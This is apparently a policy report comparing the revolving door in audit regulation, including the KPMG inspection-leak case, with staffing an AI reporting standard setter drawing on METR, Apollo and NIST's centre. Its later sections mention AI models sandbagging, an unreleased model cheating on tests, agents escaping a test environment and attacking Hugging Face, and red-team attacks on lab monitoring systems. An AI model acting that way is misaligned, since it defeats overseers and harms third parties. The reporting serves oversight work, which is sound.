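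The first two tests are weaker than they look. A delay doesn't rule out leaks, because a person hired from the PCAOB can keep getting secrets from former colleagues. The timing of hiring could also bias the comparison with FASB. A firm that has just had an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year anyway, so if firms hire inspectors after bad years and FASB staff at any time, the inspectors will appear to help more even if they do nothing. A statistical model can adjust for past results, but probably not perfectly.

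Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex (2024), in *Does audit firm hiring of former PCAOB personnel improve audit quality?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that firms with more expertise from the PCAOB had fewer clients that had to restate, or correct, their published accounts. Among clients at high risk of misstatement, the firms also gave more accurate opinions on internal controls. These clients also had lower discretionary accruals, a measure based on gaps between reported profit and cash flow that may indicate manipulation.

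One plausible reason for such an effect is that PCAOB staff see the methods of many different firms, as practitioners in George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* told the researchers. Many audit partners spend their whole careers at one firm and know only its methods and a few clients.

Both papers could be right. Former inspectors might prevent some serious failures at risky clients without making much difference to an ordinary audit. But firms that hire inspectors after a bad report presumably make other changes too, and those changes could account for the better audits. In the evidence so far, hiring former inspectors is more consistently linked to better inspection results than to better audits.

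### The KPMG inspection lists

KPMG was an extreme example between 2015 and 2017. The firm admitted the facts in the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019).

The PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013. KPMG made better inspection results a priority and hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of KPMG. POGO reports that his pay rose from about $240,000 to $525,000.

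Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files and took them on a personal hard drive. They included the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, the focus of each inspection and the criteria for choosing audits. Within days of Sweet's arrival at KPMG, his supervisor, Thomas Whittle, asked for the list and got it. Whittle was acting on instructions from David Middendorf, who ran the firm's audit quality group. Sweet testified that Middendorf had told him to remember where his paycheck came from. Middendorf testified that he had asked Sweet to share only what he was allowed to.

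The 2015 list came too late for KPMG to rewrite much. Auditors have 45 days after signing a report to assemble their final workpapers, and KPMG had already locked the files for all but two of the audits. Instead, Sweet told some partners why the PCAOB had selected their audits, so that they could prepare better answers. He also helped a consultant build a model to predict the 2016 selections. The following year he sent a colleague the PCAOB's confidential comments on another firm's audit of a Spanish bank, which the colleague wanted for a pitch to a different Spanish bank.

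Sweet had also lobbied KPMG to hire his friend Cynthia Holder, who was still a PCAOB inspector. She sent him confidential information before she joined the firm in August 2015. POGO reports that, according to Sweet's testimony, she also phoned him during an inspection of a KPMG audit to ask whether to write up a possible problem. He advised her not to, and she agreed.

The next list came from Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector who was angry about missing a promotion. On 28 March 2016 he read Holder the names of thirteen KPMG clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. This time KPMG had signed the audit reports but had not yet locked the workpapers. Sweet, Holder and others went back over the files for seven of the banks and proposed revisions, and the audit teams decided which to adopt. To hide the purpose of this work, the partner David Britt told the teams it was part of a routine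 review of 35 banks.

The PCAOB's inspectors then had no criticism of how KPMG had audited banks' general allowances for bad loans, which had been a persistent weakness. They cited two of the re-reviewed audits as good examples. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the same area in six of them. The contrast gives some idea of how much the advance notice had helped KPMG, although inspectors who had just been deceived may have looked harder the second time.

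Wada wanted a job at KPMG and had sent Holder his résumé. In early 2017 he passed on another list, which by February covered 47 audits. These audits were still under way, so the firm could have changed much more. But a partner whom Sweet warned about a coming inspection suspected a leak. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in a settlement that also covered widespread cheating by its auditors on internal training exams. Prosecutors charged Sweet, Holder, Wada, Whittle, Middendorf and Britt. All but Middendorf and Wada pleaded guilty. In 2019 a jury acquitted those two of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free while they appealed.

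The criminal case then failed over the definition of property. In 2022 an appeals court held in a different case that a government agency's confidential information about planned regulations was not property under the wire fraud law. Prosecutors conceded in their July 2023 *Motion Information Statement* to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit that the PCAOB's lists had value only for regulating, so taking them did not count as fraud either. By March 2024 none of the six convictions remained. Holder had already served eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

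Other penalties lasted. All six lost the right to practise before the SEC, and most lost or gave up their accounting licences, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). KPMG's former head of audit paid $100,000 for failing to stop the scheme. KPMG now locks its electronic workpapers within two business days and told POGO it no longer recruits directly from its regulators.

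Auditors can exploit inspections without stolen documents if they can predict which audits will be inspected. In *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, Aobdia and Petacchi studied the inspections that large audit firms carry out on themselves. They found that partners could predict which of their audits the firm would inspect, and that their teams concentrated their effort on those. A former inspector could improve such predictions from experience alone.

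The trial also revealed that Hanson, and sometimes Franzel, met KPMG partners privately before the firm's formal meetings with the PCAOB board to go over what would come up. These private meetings were legal, and Hanson testified that he offered them to every firm. Neither came from the Big Four, though Franzel later became an adviser to EY.

### Regulators who used to work for the auditor

Researchers have measured what happens when people move from audit firms to a regulator, the SEC. The agency's Division of Corporation Finance reviews companies' published accounts. In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the work histories of more than 250 of the division's accountants, and linked them to over 19,000 reviews. They called a reviewer "connected" if her former firm audited the company under review. The tie is indirect, because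 she reviews the accounts of her old firm's client, not the firm's own work.

When companies later had to restate their accounts, teams with no connected reviewer had flagged the error in 32% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for teams with a connected reviewer, depending on team size. These rates come from McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, a university account of the final study. The researchers' 2024 summary of the working paper gives a smaller gap, with connected teams about 30% less likely to catch an error, possibly because that figure adjusts for differences between the reviews.

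Connected teams asked fewer questions about the accounting and were less likely to ask about the part that later proved wrong. When they did ask about that part, they were less likely to get the company to correct it.

Toynbee, in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, stresses that this happens even though the reviewers have no personal stake in the outcome. She suspects the bias is subconscious. That would fit Kwak's idea of cultural capture, but other explanations are possible. A reviewer who hopes to return to her old firm does have a stake. Or she may simply know the firm's procedures, trust them and ask fewer questions, which also lets the error through.

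The bias is strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then tapers off. It is also weaker among people who had another job between leaving the audit firm and joining the SEC, which suggests that time away from the firm matters, not just experience as a regulator. If the people most attached to their old firms leave the SEC early, their departure could account for some of the decline.

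The SEC seems to separate reviewers from their old firms' clients for only about a year. In her first year, a reviewer had a 3% chance of being assigned a company her former employer had audited. The chance rose to 25% in her second year, roughly what random assignment would produce if each of the Big Four audited about a quarter of the companies.

About 76% of the reviewers had Big Four ties, so many of the "unconnected" ones must have come from a rival firm. In effect, the study often compares a Deloitte alumna reviewing a Deloitte client with an EY alumna, rather than an outsider, reviewing one. It can detect favouritism towards a particular firm but would miss any outlook that all former auditors share. It also can't show whether career civil servants would catch more errors than either.

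In *Who Benefits from a Revolving Door Between the SEC and Public Accounting Firms?*, Byard (2020), an accounting professor who spent a year at the SEC, defends its hiring from accounting firms. He argues that the revolving door exists by design, because audit methods change quickly and the people who understand the changes are new partners and senior managers, not partners who retired years ago. Recruits have to cut ties with their firms, and those in the Office of the Chief Accountant only advise the SEC's commissioners, who also hear from economists and academics. He adds that career regulators probably have incentive problems of their own.

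These points are reasonable, but the safeguards have gaps. The reviewers that Kubic and colleagues studied don't only advise but also question companies directly. And people who have cut ties can restore them. POGO traces the career of Wes Bricker, who went from PwC to an SEC fellowship, back to PwC, to the SEC again as chief accountant, and then to PwC as a vice chair. It is less clear that such exits make regulators lenient. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) describes the research on departures of SEC enforcement staff as inconclusive.

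Toynbee doesn't want the SEC to stop hiring from industry either. She thinks former auditors know where to look for trouble and that a small agency would struggle to keep them away from their old firms' clients for long.

A recent case shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether overseers' ties to a firm affect its inspections. In August 2026 the PCAOB reported that the share of inspected Big Four audits with serious deficiencies had fallen from 20% to 8% in a year. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer points out that the PCAOB's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all came from EY. Neither agency has said whether these officials recused themselves from decisions about the firm.

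Kramer admits that any explanation is speculative. The SEC has recently cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced most of its board, and he suspects that oversight became laxer in general. Rates also fell at the other three firms, which fits laxer oversight better than loyalty to EY. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' advocacy group, attributes the lower rates to progress by the firms. The inspection process is confidential, so the public can't check these explanations.

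### Alumni on audit committees

Ties to a former firm can also help. A company's audit committee is the group of directors responsible for its financial reporting, and some include a former partner of the firm that audits the company. Brant Christensen, Thomas Omer, Marjorie Shelley and Paul Wong studied 4,906 companies over nine years starting in 2004. In an average year, about 6% had such a member, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study Finds Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big Four Alumni* (2019).

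These companies were 21% less likely to misstate their results and 26% less likely to be late in reporting serious weaknesses in their financial controls. They also paid lower audit fees and published their annual reports sooner. They were less likely to dismiss their auditor. This could look like favouritism, but the researchers saw no sign that it compromised the audits.

Their explanation is that the former partner knows how the firm works and can help it do the right checks. The committee and the auditor both want reliable accounts, so loyalty to the firm and duty to the company are mostly compatible. An inspector is supposed to find what the auditor missed, so the same loyalty conflicts with the job.

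The 21% figure calls for some caution. Well-run companies may be better at attracting former audit partners. The researchers also used restatements to identify misstatements, and a company restates only if somebody finds the error, so fewer restatements can mean fewer errors or less searching. The same problem affects the finding by Krishnan and colleagues. The SEC study gives a specific reason to worry about less searching, since reviewers with a tie to the auditor caught fewer errors.

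The finding probably applies to only some of a standard setter's decisions. Developers and readers both benefit if a safety report clearly describes how a test was set up, and a former lab employee who knows how such tests go wrong can help write a rule requiring this. Developers' and readers' interests diverge on whether a developer must disclose an embarrassing result, and familiarity with the lab is more likely to do harm in that decision.

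### Consequences for rule writers

The SEC can deal with a reviewer's old ties by assigning her a different company to review, but a standard setter doesn't have that option because each of its rules applies to every developer. It could recuse a member from a decision, but there are so few frontier developers that most decisions will affect her old employer.

It therefore has to rely more on bias fading with time and on hiring from a mix of employers. If the SEC's pattern holds for rule writers, someone who joins a board straight from a lab would spend most of a five-year term, the length FASB uses, in the period when the bias is strongest. Working at a university or government institute for a few years first should reduce the bias, though her knowledge would be less current.

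People who write rules can also favour particular clients, if the rule is narrow enough. Toynbee recounts a 2021 *New York Times* investigation of tax lawyers who moved from the Big Four to the US Treasury, drafted regulations that benefited their former firms' clients, and then returned to the firms with promotions and higher pay.

Staff departures seem less dangerous for a rule writer than for an inspector. The former FASB staff in the study by Hendricks and colleagues were no help with inspections, though former rule writers could still do harm in other ways. This finding suggests an advantage in keeping an AI standard setter out of inspections, since its members would then have no inspection plans to take with them when they leave.

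Audit firms hired inspectors after bad inspection reports, so tough oversight can create demand for the overseers. The prospect of a job therefore need not make a rule writer lenient. It might instead tempt them to write a complicated standard, because a developer that has to follow one has good reason to hire someone who helped write it.

A standard setter would still learn some secrets. While it drafts a rule, developers might show it unpublished tests or results that their rivals would like to see. KPMG's use of the comments on another firm's audit shows how quickly a firm can turn such material into a sales pitch. Leaks could also be hard to punish. Most of the KPMG defendants at least lost or gave up their accounting licences, but people who test AI models have no equivalent licence.

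## Where the knowledge needed to judge AI safety reports sits

An AI standard setter could avoid much of accounting's trouble by recruiting people who have never worked for a frontier developer, if those people know enough. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect a shortage of people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and write that this expertise "has increasingly consolidated within the private sector". Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI advisor, so they know the government's side of the problem. But they give no figures, and the private sector includes non-profits and consultancies that build no frontier models.

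No one seems to have published figures on how many people can evaluate a frontier model or where they work. Such figures would also be hard to interpret, because judging a safety report takes several skills, some of which have little to do with building AI.

### Six kinds of expertise

| Expertise | Who has it | Inside access it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing evaluations | Labs, outside evaluators, universities | Little |
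| Eliciting a model's full capability | Labs, a few outside evaluators | A lot: unreleased models, versions without safeguards, computing time |
| How labs train models and use them internally | Labs | Almost total: records and staff |
| Biology and cybersecurity | Universities, biosecurity groups, security firms, governments | None to learn the subject, some to test a model on it |
| Statistics and measurement | Universities, measurement institutes, many industries | Almost none |
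| Report design | Accountants, lawyers, existing standard setters, some evaluators | Almost none |

One of the best-known AI evaluations came from outside the labs. METR, a small non-profit in Berkeley, tracks how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing to beat each other's scores on METR's chart. University researchers design evaluations too. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, gives the example of older tests that checked only whether a flight-booking agent had booked the right flight, so an agent could pass despite making a huge mistake along the way. Somebody with no lab experience could write a rule requiring testers to examine every step.

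Elicitation is harder to learn outside AI developers. Anyone can practise on public models, but the final judgement is about a particular new model, often before its release and without its safeguards. Even a skilled outsider may have to take the developer's word for some things. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. It also asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

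Only the labs know in detail how they train their models and what they use them for internally. A risk report Anthropic published in February 2026 shows why this matters. In it, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the tests that could have settled the question had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

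An outside statistician can see that such a survey could miss a sizeable minority, even if all 16 people said the model could not do the job and Anthropic had picked them at random. If 17% of the staff disagreed, a random group of 16 would still be unanimous about 5% of the time (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). But the statistician cannot tell how Anthropic chose the 16, how much they had used the model, or whether they felt free to give an inconvenient answer. Finding out would require internal records or conversations with staff.

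Much of this internal knowledge consists of facts rather than skills, and the facts go out of date. Someone who left a lab in 2024 has no first-hand knowledge of how it uses its agents today. A standard setter that wants current information needs a right to ask developers for it, and hiring their former employees is a poor substitute. Former employees would still be useful because they know what to ask for, much as Toynbee thinks former auditors know where to look for trouble.

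Biology and cybersecurity were established fields long before anyone tested AI models on them. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A biologist can judge whether a test covers the steps in making a weapon that actually stop people. She might still need a colleague who understands elicitation to judge whether the model could have scored higher.

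Statisticians are easy to find outside the labs, but applying their methods to AI is harder. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) refers to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. A board could already require developers to publish margins of error, but nobody inside or outside the labs can yet say with much confidence how well a test score predicts real-world harm.

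Report design means writing requirements that companies will all interpret the same way and that readers can use. Accountants and lawyers have long experience with this. Some evaluators are also learning it, and METR's *Careers* page mentions contributions to STREAM and to another evaluation standard, AEF-1.

### What outsiders find when a lab lets them in

What outsiders have found inside labs so far suggests that labs do not have a large lead in skill. METR's *Updates* page describes two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that a lab uses to monitor its own AI agents. One METR employee did this at Anthropic, and another did it at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a non-profit lab. Both exercises found vulnerabilities that METR calls novel. METR is describing its own work, and a new reviewer will find something wrong with most systems, but the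 outsiders clearly had enough skill to be useful once they had access.

A few days of access is not enough, though. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they handed a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

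The claim that most evaluation expertise is inside the labs therefore seems right for knowledge of internal records and probably right for elicitation. It is mostly wrong for biology, statistics and report design. People who combine several of these skills are presumably rare outside the labs, but a board with seven members and a technical staff doesn't need to find them all in one person.

How much insider bias the board should accept depends on whether outsiders have the knowledge a rule requires. For a rule about margins of error, outsiders already know most of what they need, so there is little reason to accept an insider's bias. The case for an insider is stronger when the board has to decide, for example, how much extra training turns an internal model into a new one.

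### Pay and shares

Anyone who hires AI evaluators competes with the labs. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs. A repost of METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* lists a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, with "much higher" pay possible for exceptional people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports advertised salaries of up to $503,000 by 2026.

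Labs usually also pay people partly in shares, which a non-profit can't offer. METR's founder, Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limited METR's recruiting to some degree, given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. In 2026, when METR had about 35 employees, she told Business Insider that the problem was talent rather than money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, enough to pay 35 people $450,000 each for more than four years. So it can probably afford more salaries, but money may still limit its recruiting when candidates would have to give up shares worth millions to join.

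The gap is wider for governments. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has a budget of $10 million a year. Paying about twenty people METR's highest advertised salary would use all of it.

Shares also create a conflict of interest that can outlast the job. A board member who still held $2 million of shares in her former lab would lose $20,000 if the board passed a disclosure rule that reduced the lab's value by 1%. FASB requires members to resign from their previous employers, but resigning would not remove this conflict unless she also sold the shares, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists having no such holdings as a condition of independence for people who evaluate a company. A standard setter would need a broader condition because its rules also affect the lab's competitors.

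### METR and Apollo Research

Independent evaluators are the obvious alternative to labs as a source of staff, but the two groups of people overlap. METR began in 2022 as the evaluation team of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. According to METR's *Beth Barnes* page, its founder worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting AI progress, and at OpenAI she helped develop safety targets and tested ways of overseeing models. Her career illustrates how a standard setter that hires from an evaluator can still get people with lab experience.

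Donations fund METR. The largest early grant, about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project, which raises money from philanthropists, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Later donors include other foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a little from advising the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models, and METR describes this free use as significant.

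METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Barnes wrote in an earlier post that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of the funding. METR now refuses donations from anyone employed by a frontier AI company. It also commits to disclosing in its assessments any conflicts of interest it can't remove.

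Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against the people in charge of them, takes money from the organisations it works for. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks them to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become a self-supporting industry. Apollo refuses work where the fee depends on the result, and it refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also excludes staff from any evaluation in which they have a financial interest.

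These rules are sensible, but a client that pays a fixed fee can still decide not to hire the same evaluator again. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds before 2008. METR avoids this problem by refusing fees. Both organisations still depend on labs for access, and METR would have to pay for computing time if the labs stopped providing it free.

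Evaluators also have biases. METR exists to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. A board member from METR might want safety reports to spend many pages on that danger and few on other topics, such as privacy. She might also favour tests that METR invented, or rules that increase demand for outside evaluators. Labs would probably object to some of this, so it is a different bias from expertise capture, but replacing lab alumni with METR alumni would not make the board neutral.

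The supply of evaluators is also small. METR lists 27 people as technical staff. If a standard setter hired ten of them, it would gain some excellent people, but one of the main organisations that check the labs would lose more than a third of its technical staff. It might do better to hire a few evaluators and fill the other posts with statisticians, biologists and people who know how to write standards.

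### Access that a lab can withdraw

Outside evaluators have gained much more access over the last few years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had no formal arrangements or commitments about access in its early work with the labs. In a study in February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the companies also disclosed non-public information, such as how they used the models themselves.

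After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to that. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

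OpenAI announced its own arrangements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. In a blog post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said assessors may see source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's first pilot lasts six weeks.

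Apollo's conditions are tighter than METR's at Anthropic. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can't publish what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can also request redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms appear in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of OpenAI's promise.

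Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. She also thinks interviews with employees matter because employees "tell you what you're missing" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

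Some restrictions are reasonable, since a lab has secrets and a duty to protect its customers' data. But each lab chooses its evaluators and negotiates the terms, and the Associated Press notes that labs can limit evaluators' access or dispense with their evaluations. An evaluator that wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to soften its findings. There is no sign that METR or Apollo has done so, and METR has published embarrassing findings, including that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on its tests. However, readers can't know what evaluators that were denied access would have found.

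Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had later become more open in the talks. This is useful evidence about capture because it describes what the companies did, whereas the 2024 study by Wei and colleagues relied on experts' opinions. The negotiations look like an example of what those experts called information management, although the dispute was over what the public could learn about a company rather than what a law should say.

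Wei and colleagues also found that "academic capture", meaning industry influence over university research, came up in ten of the 17 interviews. A professor may depend on a lab for grants, computing time or jobs for her students. A standard setter should therefore ask who funded an academic candidate's work, just as it would ask who paid an evaluator's fees.

### How the accounting labour market differs

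A standard setter for frontier AI reporting would have to recruit from a much smaller pool of experts than an accounting standard setter does, because frontier AI evaluation is only a few years old, while accounting knowledge has had a century to spread.

| | Accounting | Frontier AI evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where people learn the work | The Big Four and hundreds of smaller firms | A handful of labs and a few small evaluators |
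| Licence | Required to sign an audit; authorities can withdraw it | None |
| University training | Standard degrees | Degrees in the separate subjects |
| Alumni elsewhere | Many, in companies, investment firms, universities and government | Few so far |
| Methods | Detailed auditing standards | Unsettled and changing quickly |
| Shares | Auditors may not own shares in companies they audit | Lab staff often own shares in the company whose models they test |

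The number of employers affects how well a board can balance its members. An AI board with three members from labs could easily include former employees of most of the leading US developers. If all three were recused from a decision, the remaining members might include nobody who had worked on elicitation.

AI evaluators are not licensed, so no authority can bar one from the work for leaking a lab's secrets or slanting a judgement. Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a profession with stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest, so that it stops being "a waystation to frontier company employment".

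Universities train accounting experts outside the big firms, including the academics who have sat on FASB. They also teach the statistics, computer science and biology used in AI evaluation, but their researchers usually can't study a frontier model before its release. An accounting professor can use published accounts to test whether a standard works. Better safety reports would help AI researchers do the same, so the standard setter's rules could gradually enlarge its recruiting pool.

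Because methods in AI evaluation are unsettled, a bright newcomer can catch up sooner than in auditing. Most of what an audit partner learns over twenty years stays useful, whereas a technique for eliciting a model's capabilities may become obsolete within a year or two. METR became a leading evaluator within about four years of its founding. But unsettled methods also do less to constrain an expert's bias. An auditor who wants to favour an old employer has to work around detailed rules, while an AI evaluator often has to rely on judgement, which is harder for anyone else to challenge.

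The largest difference between the two fields is that labs, unlike audit firms, write the reports that the standards would govern. A board drawn from the labs would decide what its members' former, and perhaps future, employers must disclose. The accounting equivalent would be a FASB whose members all came from the finance departments of four companies and wrote rules only for those four.

For this reason, the fairly reassuring evidence on audit firms applies poorly to labs. METR and Apollo, which check other organisations' work, are more like audit firms. But they have less to fear from the lawsuits and enforcement actions that made audit firms cautious. Their caution depends more on their reputations and on the concern about AI that brought many of their staff to the work.

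## Government institutes as holders of expertise

Some of the people who can judge a safety report already work for governments. The United States and the United Kingdom both announced testing institutes in November 2023, and the European Union's AI Office enforces its AI Act. Staff at these bodies can compare models from competing companies, which few lab employees can do before release. They also answer to politicians, and politics made 2026 difficult for the American institute.

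### NIST and its testing centre

NIST, a federal laboratory founded in 1901, maintains the country's measurement standards and publishes technical guidelines that are mostly voluntary for companies. It also has long experience testing commercial products. Since the early 2000s, for example, it has run face-recognition software on images the makers have never seen and published the error rates under each maker's name. Outsiders want something fairly similar for frontier AI.

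NIST has also made a mistake that looks a lot like expertise capture, except that the experts with the bias came from another part of the government. In 2006 it issued a standard for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. One method in the standard came from the National Security Agency (NSA), and cryptographers soon pointed out that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict the output. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that the NSA could do this. In a review that year, NIST's outside advisory committee urged it to hire more cryptographers of its own and rely less on the NSA.

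NIST's AI testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it helps industry develop voluntary standards and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is also industry's main point of contact in the government and must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. CAISSI might therefore hesitate to write a strict reporting rule, because a foreign regulator could copy it.

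In March 2026, slides NIST (2026) prepared for the same advisory committee listed three agreements with frontier labs. The agreements give the centre access to models before and after release, waive the terms of service so that its testers can try to break a model's safeguards, and provide for confidential sharing of the results. The centre had separate research agreements with METR, SecureBio, the think tank RAND and several universities, among others.

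The centre had also drafted guidelines on making automated evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible, and NIST had published a document on statistical models for evaluations. This is already close to a standard setter's work, though neither document obliges a developer to report anything. (NIST was preparing drafts for outside standards committees as well.)

### Ten million dollars and short stays

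The centre's $10 million budget has not changed since fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

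NIST's recruitment page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, lists several ways to work with the institute, including federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits. CAISI is looking for software engineers, AI researchers, biologists, cybersecurity experts and people who know how to validate measurements. That mix is about right for a standard setter too, except that it leaves out people who know how to design reports.

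The highest ordinary federal salaries are a little below $200,000, while METR's advertised range for researchers starts at $250,000. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, acknowledged the difficulty to the House committee and said he wants an organisation that can attract talented people for "tours of duty". The NIST slides end with questions for the advisory committee, including how to speed up the recruitment of AI researchers.

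Short tours keep knowledge current, but if bias fades as slowly among AI testers as it did among the SEC's reviewers, someone who comes from a lab for two years and then returns would be at her most biased for the whole stay. Guest researchers can pose a worse problem because they often stay on another employer's payroll. That is acceptable for a university biologist, but for a lab employee it would amount to secondment from the lab.

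### From Paul Christiano to an acting director

People with lab experience helped run the centre from early on. Paul Christiano, who had worked on aligning language models at OpenAI, became its head of AI safety in April 2024. He had also founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Before his appointment, VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST staff objected to it because of his links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned about AI risk. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House rather than a lab, but she left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic.

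The next attempt to put a lab alumnus in a senior post came in April 2026, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office. Accounts differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department picked Fall. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times, reported that he was days into the job when the White House asked him to resign.

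Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and some officials thought Burns was removed because of this feud, though no one has confirmed that on the record. If they were right, the White House removed him because it was angry with his former employer. A standard setter would also worry about Burns's links to Anthropic, but as a conflict of interest, which it could have handled by recusing him from decisions about Anthropic's models.

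Fall resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the Commerce Department confirmed the resignation and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, the acting head. An unnamed Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none by 8 November, according to the Associated Press.

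Much of what the public knows about this period comes from people who would not give their names.

| Event in 2026 | On the record | From unnamed sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burns leaves, April | Commerce Department names Fall as director | White House asked Burns to resign |
| Notice about testing agreements disappears, May | The notice is gone from the department's website | White House officials ordered its removal |
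| Publication halts, June | Members of Congress of both parties complain | Administration officials told the centre to stop issuing model assessments |
| Fall leaves, July | Commerce Department confirms it | The post was always temporary |
| Centre moves towards the White House, October and November | White House does not answer specific questions | Three senior officials to move; staff asked to report informally to a White House office |

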